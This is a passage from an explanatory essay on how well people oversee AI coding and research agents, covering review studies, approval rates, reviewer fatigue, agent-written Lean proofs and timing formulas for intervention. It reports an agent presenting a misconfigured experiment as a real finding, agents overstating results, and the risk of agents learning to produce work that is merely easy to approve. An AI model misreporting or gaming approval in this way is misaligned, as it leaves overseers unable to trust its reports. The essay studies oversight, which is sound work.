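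| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

People who missed a defect were usually confident in the code. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.50 on the refund task, where most people found the defect, and 4.08 on the overlapping classes, where almost nobody did.

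### Checking the wrong thing

Few of the misses came from people who simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Step | Attempts that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

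Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop was the 25 attempts in which participants checked something, but nothing relevant. Many people reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own code. On the refund task, even a sensible test with a canceled charge would have looked fine. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero.

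Participants had full authority over the code and decided what to hand in. Most didn't notice the silent defects, because the checks passed and gave them no reason to suspect a particular requirement. Some also lacked the necessary skill. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using agents a lot doesn't seem to teach people how to review the agents' work.

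People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Finding the defect probably caused part of that gap, because repairing and retesting code takes time. The rate of keystrokes didn't differ, but successful attempts included more time without typing (62% compared with 43%), so a manager who tracked keyboard activity could mistake careful reading for idleness.

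### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for task difficulty, and they suggest that a single success may have been enough to restore people's trust.

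They call this evidence suggestive, since the first group had only 12 people and the second only six. The second group's 9% fix rate is also a little odd. Participants who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects, so the second group should have returned to about that rate if the extra care had simply worn off. Either a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were to begin with, or chance accounts for some of the drop.

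Showing people their results may have helped more. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognized defects more often. Practice could explain some of the rise, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. By contrast, early errors alone hadn't made Beck and colleagues' participants more accurate.

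The 39% figure depends heavily on which six defects the researchers planted. The tasks were short, 23 of the 36 participants rated themselves intermediate, and at least one put in less effort because the work felt low-stakes. Professional reviewers know their own systems better and have more reason to care, but they review much larger changes, often in code that several other people and agents have worked on.

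Reviewing tests instead of code may not be easier. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about how a piece of code should behave. They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

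### Shortcuts in professional work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. The developers set limits and instructions beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing. They usually did little watching, possibly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

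Reviewers found the work hard because they hadn't written the code. One developer spent a long time working out where to change a font size. Reviewers also had to start again whenever the agent fixed something, because it might also have changed other parts of the code.

The developers had adopted four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
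- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file changes and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but they are least reliable where review matters most. Silent defects, by definition, pass the tests, and developers who defer to the agent on an unfamiliar language are unlikely to catch its mistakes.

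Not all developers took shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked carefully when adding to an old, complicated system but let agents work freely on prototypes.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews show which shortcuts some experienced users take, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many defects they let through.

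### Approving almost everything

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover far more people but reveal less about their thinking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command or take another action.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company also ran the same commands past an automated check called auto mode. The four combinations follow from its published totals:

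| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

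The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several plans, so the software asks for permission much less often. Still, the gap is so large that more motivated reviewers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the kind of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

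These figures are about permission requests, which each cover one command and give little context, whereas a person substituted for the reviewer can examine the whole change. Even so, a company that relies on a person clicking "approve" dozens of times a day probably has much less protection than it thinks.

### More freedom and more interruptions

As people get used to Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user), and experienced users did so in around 9%.

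Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, since people interrupted most often to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment. The data don't measure how many mistakes the same users missed, and users who no longer approve each action need to interrupt more even if they aren't watching more closely.

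The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, but it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, like the robots that called their operator only for failures they could detect.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than knowledge of agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise in the task. After adjustment for the kind of work and other factors, 15% of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the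 time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Working in software made little difference to users' success. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others. This seems to conflict with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that better programmers caught more defects. But code could count as a verified success by passing tests, even if it had silent defects that the tests missed. A coding background may matter mostly for catching such defects.

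### Rejecting plans

People seem to exercise more judgment over plans than over individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In the sessions Anthropic analyzed for expertise, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

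A user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught a mistake, and may just prefer another approach. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at problematic actions. In the study, 48 people worked on the live web with agents that operate websites for a user. The study compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

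Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. No strategy was best on every measure of users' opinions. Interviews and other comments suggested that having a stop button wasn't enough, because people intervened when they recognized that a moment called for judgment.

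For the gift-card shop, this is a reason for the programmer to agree on a plan before the coder agent starts. She might insist that the repair cover refunds, which would prevent the defect rather than leave her to find it later. But she would still have to check that the agent had followed the plan, and several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to assume that their agents had.

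### Does oversight wear people down?

A company might hope that reviewers will improve with time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that they are more likely to get worse, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Overseeing an agent requires attention, an understanding of what it is doing and skill in the task itself.
2. People who use AI heavily practice the task less and fall into approving its work quickly.
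3. They therefore become worse at catching the agent's mistakes.
4. If developers train agents on users' approval, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. This would weaken oversight further.

Research on automation supports the first step well. The evidence for the second is of several kinds. The decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that attention can fall within a single session, though tiredness or habit would explain that without any loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of weaker critical thinking among AI users, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain connectivity was measured while people were using the model, so the result doesn't establish a lasting loss.

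The third step is mostly an inference. The Polish colonoscopy study is probably the closest evidence of a decline over months, but it measured how doctors worked without AI, not how well they supervised it. A proper test would follow the same reviewers for months and check whether they caught fewer planted defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse than other participants at catching silent defects. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the experiment had 36 participants and did not measure them over time.

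Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possibility. They point out that users already tend to prefer models that agree with them too readily, and that a tired reviewer's approval looks the same in the training data as a careful one's. These points make the feedback loop plausible but don't show that it has happened with coding agents.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend six kinds of remedy and want companies to combine them.

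| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | A reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioral monitoring | The company plants known errors and tracks whether reviewers catch them |
| Training and exercises | Developers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks or rotate between tasks |
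| Role design | The reviewer is not someone who benefits from approval |

Some of these measures have more support than others. Grouping changes and scheduling breaks make sense if reviewers stop paying attention after many small requests. Planted errors show directly whether reviewers are catching mistakes, but their effect as a reminder may be brief if vigilance fades as quickly as it seemed to after a visible failure.

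Another suggestion is to track how long people spend on reviews. Time distinguished good attempts from bad ones in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment but not in Beck and colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that any measure used as a target can lose its value. For example, a reviewer who knows that her manager is timing her can leave the code open without reading it.

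Role design matters because the other remedies assume that the reviewer has a fair chance of doing the job. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, warns that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise effectively. Those users risk becoming "liability sponges," much like the operators Elish describes in her work on moral crumple zones.

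### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's interruption data partly support the objection, since users change how they supervise as they gain experience, but it is unknown whether they supervise better.

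Others expect better tools and more transparency to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools can help but argue that explanations may be wrong, may anchor people's judgment and often go unread. They seem to be right. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's reasoning because it took too much time or contained too much information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people faster at finding an agent's errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

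The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training AI on people's preferences will also train it on their lapses in judgment.

A more modest alternative, as in auto mode, is to have a separate automated check take over the decisions that people make badly and leave them the rest. Mitchell and colleagues favor such checks as a supplement to human review. The experiment with paid testers is fairly strong evidence for letting the checks replace human review of single commands, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This arrangement would also leave people with harder cases and less practice, the problem Bainbridge described.

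### Writing the tests or the code

If reviewing is this unreliable, the programmer might keep more control by writing the code or the tests herself. Dissanayake and colleagues had every participant review an agent's code, Kaufman and Murali had every participant judge an AI's assertions, and Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on interviews. None of them compared reviewers with people who wrote the code or tests, so their results give only indirect evidence on whether writing them would give her more control.

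The results are more encouraging for tests. In 31 of the 71 attempts with a silent defect, participants never checked a risk specific to the task. When they produced evidence that exposed the defect, they usually fixed it. Someone who writes tests from the requirements, before seeing the code, has to think about what could go wrong. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters and wrote a test for it, which the code failed. But people who wrote good tests may have been better programmers, so asking everyone to write tests might help less than these results suggest.

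One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let an agent rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. This would give the tester a lot of control, but only if the tests captured everything the product had to do, including anything the planner had left out.

Writing the code gives a person a deeper understanding of it. Another of the developers said they could review their own code much faster than anyone else's, and Endsley and Kiris's participants also understood a situation better when they had made the choices themselves. But if the programmer misunderstands how refunds work, she may repeat the mistake when she reviews her own repair. She also loses most of the time the agent would have saved. When planning with the agent wasn't working, the same developer compromised by writing the most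 important part of the code and letting the agent do the rest.

Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply by reusing Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks and randomly assigning half the participants to write tests before seeing the agent's code. If those participants fixed well over 39% of the silent defects, companies would have a good reason to move people from reviewing to testing.

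## People directing large teams of agents

Claude Code users approve nearly every action their agent proposes but reject many of its plans. A designer could give people only the few roles where they seem to exercise judgment and leave the rest to agents, instead of letting people take any role in a pipeline. Eric Drexler proposed an arrangement of this kind, the open agency model.

### Choosing among plans

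In the open agency model, AI systems propose plans, criticize them and carry them out. People choose among them. In Drexler's words, "choice is a human function," which AI systems support by evaluating the options and explaining them (*Role Architectures*, 2023). For the gift-card bug, the work might go like this:

1. Several planner agents each propose a different repair.
2. Critic agents look for weaknesses in the proposals and explain how they differ.
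3. The programmer chooses one.
4. Other agents carry it out in small steps, and the programmer can change the plan as results come in.

Drexler expected language models to "usually do approximately what we want" and sometimes make serious mistakes. It is hard to build a model that behaves well in every situation, but one with a single role, set inputs and a limited range of actions has fewer ways to go wrong. Adding roles is also cheap, since a new critic may need only a new prompt, and a second check requires computing time rather than another salary.

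MetaGPT's switch works the same way for every role, whereas Drexler singles out one for people. He defines the other roles by what they do, without saying who fills them, and notes that a single capable model could in principle play them all. However, if the same model writes and criticizes the proposals, it may miss the same problem in both roles.

Drexler also leaves out tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving. He has in mind work like building a factory or developing a drug, where people have time to compare plans. The model would therefore have been little help to the operator in Tempe or to Knight's staff once trading had begun.

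### How much a choice can convey

One reader objected that choosing a plan conveys very little about what a person wants. Choosing one of *N* proposals conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose the programmer is choosing among eight repair plans, so *N* = 8 and her choice conveys up to three bits. The plans might differ in whether they cover refunds, whether they correct past charges and whether they change the checkout page. Those three yes-or-no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of answers, one for each plan, so her choice settles all three. But if all eight plans round refunds the same way, her choice has no effect on rounding.

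Giving a person more plans to choose from doesn't help much, because doubling the number adds only one bit to what the choice conveys. A person who could read four billion plans would convey about 32 bits by choosing one. That would determine 0.4% of a one-kilobyte plan (8,000 bits), and a plan may be several kilobytes long.

The figure of log₂ *N* is also a maximum, which a person reaches only if she is equally likely to choose any of the options. For a yes-or-no decision with probability *p* of a yes, the average is

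*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so each decision conveys an average of 0.19 bits to someone who knows only that rate. They approve 61% of plans, so a decision on a plan conveys an average of 0.96 bits, about five times as much.

The reader suggested repeated feedback instead. The person would see two proposals at a time and pick the better one, and the AI would use her answer to write the next pair. Four billion proposals shown this way would yield two billion bits. The advantage is smaller at a scale people can manage, where choosing between eight proposals in four pairs conveys four bits instead of three. To convey a kilobyte, the programmer would have to judge 8,000 pairs, which at ten minutes each would take her 33 forty-hour weeks.

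Repeated feedback does let later proposals build on earlier answers. Once the programmer has preferred a plan that covers refunds, every later plan can cover them. But she can still only express a preference on points where the two proposals differ. A written comment, such as "round refunds to the nearest cent," can raise a point that no proposal has addressed. Drexler's model allows such comments, since people can give the planners goals, budgets and rough sketches, and can revise a plan after seeing results. The objection is therefore strong against a system in which people only choose between proposals, but weaker against Drexler's model as a whole.

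The calculation gives an upper limit on how precisely a person can steer by choosing, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much a decision matters. Whether to release the gift-card repair is a one-bit decision that may determine whether thousands of customers pay the wrong amount.

### Plans that the chooser can't judge

The programmer conveys three bits about her own wishes only if she can tell the eight plans apart. If the plans rely on details of the payment system that she doesn't understand, she may take the one the critic agent ranks highest. Her choice then adds nothing to the critic's ranking, so she fails the capacity test even though she has the authority to decide.

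Drexler answers in part that AI systems can explain the plans, and that people should reject plans with poor explanations. This would remove some bad plans, but not those with clear and persuasive explanations. Another reader argued that a written plan is never enough evidence, and that developers should also examine the model's internal processing when it produced the plan.

Drexler also proposes limiting the damage any one choice can do. If agents carry out a plan in small steps that people can review and reverse, the person doesn't have to be right the first time. The shop could release the repair to 1% of customers and watch for complaints. This works well for mistakes that show up quickly. But a rounding error in refunds might not appear until customers start returning things, and by then the shop may have released the repair to everyone.

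In formal mathematics, a person can direct work she couldn't possibly check herself, because a computer does the checking.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer could check, written in a programming language called Lean. Dozens of agents running the company's AI model, Claude, had written it in 11 days in August. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument rather than finding a new proof.

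A small team started the run to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed it. Peng's instructions were brief, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

Perhaps the most important human decision was how to organize the agents. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had proved and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, describes a shared tree in which each statement depends on smaller ones. An agent could split a hard statement into pieces, and others could look up which pieces were ready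 to prove. People can also contribute proofs, and substituting a person for an agent is fairly safe there because Lean checks both kinds of proof in the same way.

Setting priorities was hard because the agents' time estimates were poor. A director who moved agents away from every step marked "weeks" would have made some bad decisions. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, an important result, but they finished it that evening. Later, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks.

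People did read some of the work. One reviewer said that the agents' argument for Mazur's theorem wasn't the one mathematicians usually cite, and Claude reread the proof and confirmed this. On the last evening, a team member asked excitedly in the group chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. An agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check," because the platform had checked each statement separately and nobody had yet checked them all together.

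The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones, but their reviews weren't reliable either. On the final day, an agent approved a false lemma (a minor statement used to prove a larger one) after arguing through a case it should have computed. Another agent computed it and found a counterexample.

In a software pipeline, a reviewer who misses a mistake like this may let it reach customers. Here the worst result was wasted effort, because no agent could have given Lean a valid proof of a false lemma. If a lemma was true but too weak, the agents would also have found the problem when they tried to use it to prove the next statement up the tree.

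### What the director still has to check

The finished proof has about 13 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 15 months to get through it, and would probably miss a great deal. The theorem's statement takes one line:

for all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* > 2, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

Lean checks that the proof establishes this statement, but it doesn't check that the statement is what people meant. If someone accidentally added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*, *aⁿ* alone would be larger than *cⁿ*, and an agent could prove the statement in a few lines. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

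The same thing can happen through a definition. If a file defined "positive" in an unusual way, the line above would look right and mean something else. Anthropic therefore ran several checks after the agents finished:

- The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project.
- That build would have failed if the proof had left any gap or assumed anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
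- A comparison tool confirmed that the statement matched a reference version that used only definitions from Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.
- A separately written program checked the proof again, in case Lean's own checker had a bug.

The final statement uses only ordinary arithmetic, so a mistaken definition in the middle of the proof couldn't change what the statement means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, reviewed the result and confirmed that it assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

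Peng's role does well on three of the four tests. A director could redirect the agents at any time, could read and understand the goal, and determined what the agents would prove by setting it. Mistakes were also much easier to notice than in most pipelines, because an error that would go unnoticed in ordinary code causes a visible failure in Lean, as long as the goal is right.

But a director can count on only the properties that the checker tests. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude listed several weaknesses of the proof. It is hard to read as mathematics, and many of its theorems cover only the special cases that Fermat's theorem requires. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. When the team updated Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed, and 19% needed individual repairs. None of this makes the theorem less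 certain, but it would matter to anyone maintaining the proof or building on it.

### A thousand agents without a director

Anthropic then tried the same theorem without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that produced a proof in 28.7 hours. The proof was a seventh as long as the August one, and the team used a third as many tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. The agents coordinated through an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me.

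The only messages to the lead agent during the run were 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. Spending one minute with each agent would have taken a person almost 17 hours, more than half the run.

People had made their decisions before the agents started. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones towards it, with a one-line description of each. They also supplied the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved. They instructed the lead agent to divide up the work and told the helpers to expect assignments from it.

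This is impressive, but it doesn't show that a large team could work on a new problem without a director. The agents learned much of how to divide the proof from the 59 milestones, and the 47 lemmas saved them some of the work. In August, the agents needed someone to change how they worked when they had to find the intermediate statements themselves. Martin and colleagues call the later run a "toy experiment."

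They had to control what the agents did as well as what they proved. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no internet access, an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another system reviewed the team's actions afterward. No person could have approved every command. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the broader concern that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough.

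### The enormous theorem

Axiom Math used agents to formalize a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a complete version in Lean, which dozens of agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's engineers and mathematicians.

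The people involved did more of the planning than Anthropic's team had in August. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) lists 31 contributors, eight of them in a mathematical role. The team gave the agents an initial blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and marked out about a hundred milestones.

| | Fermat, August | Fermat, 1,000 agents | Finite simple groups |
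|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| What people supplied | The one-line goal and a platform for coordination | 60 statements, definitions, a one-sentence route and 47 proved lemmas | A blueprint based on 139 papers and books |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None | Direction by engineers and mathematicians |

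Some of the published arguments that the blueprint relied on were wrong. Most of the errors were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its published proof was wrong. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that the faulty proof dated from 1986 and that Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

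This is good evidence for replacing human review with machine checking where a proof checker exists, because specialists hadn't found the mistake in forty years. People were still useful because Lean can reject a step that doesn't follow but can't suggest another route. The two group theorists knew the subject well enough to help find one.

The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. It refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and each needs a correct definition. If someone left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the agents could not prove it. An overly broad definition would be more dangerous. If one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove but meaningless.

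How much people have to check depends on what they want to use. For Fermat's Last Theorem, they need only the final statement. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) covers a reference work of roughly 7,500 pages, and people may want to use any of its definitions and theorems in later work, so all of them need to be right. Axiom links each one to the matching passage in the original text, so a mathematician can compare the two without reading the proof.

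### Work without a proof checker

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends a similar division of labor for ordinary office work, in which people set the strategy and Claude executes it. But most office work has no equivalent of Lean to check the results, so someone has to judge them.

The research group Epoch AI tested how well models did some of its own work, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the output against the standards they apply to human employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

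In the October 2026 round, the two leading models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that required judgment.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a mistake of the kind a director would have to catch. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A director who read only the conclusions would have been misled. To discover the problem, she would have had to check how Astra set up the experiment, which is much of the work she had hoped to delegate.

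Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Fable 5.2 is from the same line of models as the thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the kind of work. An agent proving a theorem can try again until Lean accepts the proof. No comparable check exists for a research plan or the design of a chart, so a model can hand in flawed work with no sign that anything is wrong.

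The comparison is imperfect because Epoch tested single models on one organization's work, not a person directing a large team of agents. A director who commented on early drafts might have raised the scores considerably. The division of work between people and models is also changing. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step.

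Other research has produced similar results. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 900 agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research but still needed human guidance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test where agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise." Exaggerated claims would be a particular problem in the open agency model, because the person choosing a plan relies on AI systems to evaluate the options.

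## Which roles a person can hold at machine speed

One person can set a goal for a thousand agents, but she can't read everything they do. Her control depends on which role she takes. The roles differ most in how long she has to act and whether she gets an alert when she should act.

No study has compared all the roles, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on cases involving robots, drivers, traders, code reviewers and directors of large agent teams.

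| Role | Time available | What the person must know | How the need to act becomes visible | Test that usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Days or weeks before the run | What the work is for and what could go wrong | The run can't start without a goal, but nothing points to a missing limit | Capacity: nobody foresees every case |
| Choosing a plan | Minutes to days | Enough to tell the plans apart | The system presents the options | Capacity: the plans may rely on details she doesn't know |
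| Doing a step | Minutes for a robot, hours in a pipeline that waits | How to do the task and what has happened so far | The software asks for help, or she sees a failure | Effect: somebody else has fixed the plan |
| Testing | Hours if the pipeline waits, more if she writes tests beforehand | What the product must do and how it could fail | The work arrives, but nothing points to a missing test | Notice |
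| Reviewing each output | Seconds or minutes, and less as output grows | What a correct output looks like | Every output arrives in the same way, whether good or bad | Notice, then capacity as the volume rises |
| Watching for trouble | Seconds in a car, minutes in a trading firm | What normal operation looks like | An alarm, if the software detects the problem | Notice |
| Stopping the system | Seconds or minutes | Which signs justify a stop and whether stopping is safe | An alarm or visible damage | Notice: the signs often come after the harm has begun |
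| Auditing afterwards | Days or weeks | What should have happened and what did | Complaints, or a date in the calendar | Effect: the harm is already done |

When agents run at machine speed, a person can most easily hold the roles whose work comes before or after the run. The programmer at the online shop can set limits on Monday and read the audit on Friday, however many decisions the agents make in between. She can also write tests beforehand, which software can then run as fast as the agents work. Whether she can do anything useful during the run depends on two calculations.

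### Taking over in time

A takeover prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to regain situation awareness + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose the gift-card repair goes live with an error that overcharges 40 customers an hour. The shop can put things right fairly easily for up to 200 customers, so it has five hours to stop the error. The first complaint reaches the programmer after three hours. She needs 40 minutes to understand the problem, 10 to decide what to do and 10 to restore the old code, so the overcharging stops after four hours. If the complaint had taken six hours to reach her, the shop would have passed the 200-customer limit before she started.

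In this example, a programmer who worked twice as fast would save half an hour, while an automatic alert that caught the overcharging within ten minutes would save almost three hours.

Which roles a person can hold also depends on whether harm is counted per decision or in total. Nobody at Knight Capital could have stepped in between one bad trade and the next, but the loss built up over 45 minutes. A person who is too slow to control individual decisions may still be able to limit their combined effect.

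As with drivers, a designer should put slow takeover times into the formula, not average ones.

The designer can also slow the harm. If the shop releases the repair to 1% of customers, the error overcharges one person every two and a half hours, but complaints also come in more slowly. If somebody complains only after about 120 wrong charges, roughly 120 people will still pay too much before the programmer hears of it. The slow release mainly protects the customers who would have paid too much during the hour she needs to respond.

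### Keeping up with the work

The second calculation concerns review. Reviewers keep up only if

items arriving per hour × hours needed per item ≤ number of reviewers

Suppose a company's coding agents produce 120 changes an hour. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 7.8 minutes on tasks with a silent defect, including time spent using the agent. At that pace, reviewing every change would take 120 × 7.8 / 60 = 15.6 reviewers, so the company would need 16.

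A single reviewer would check 7.7 changes an hour, or 6.4% of the total. If she fixed 39% of the silent defects she came across, as participants in that study did, she would catch about 2.5% of all silent defects. Even the full team of 16 would miss 61%.

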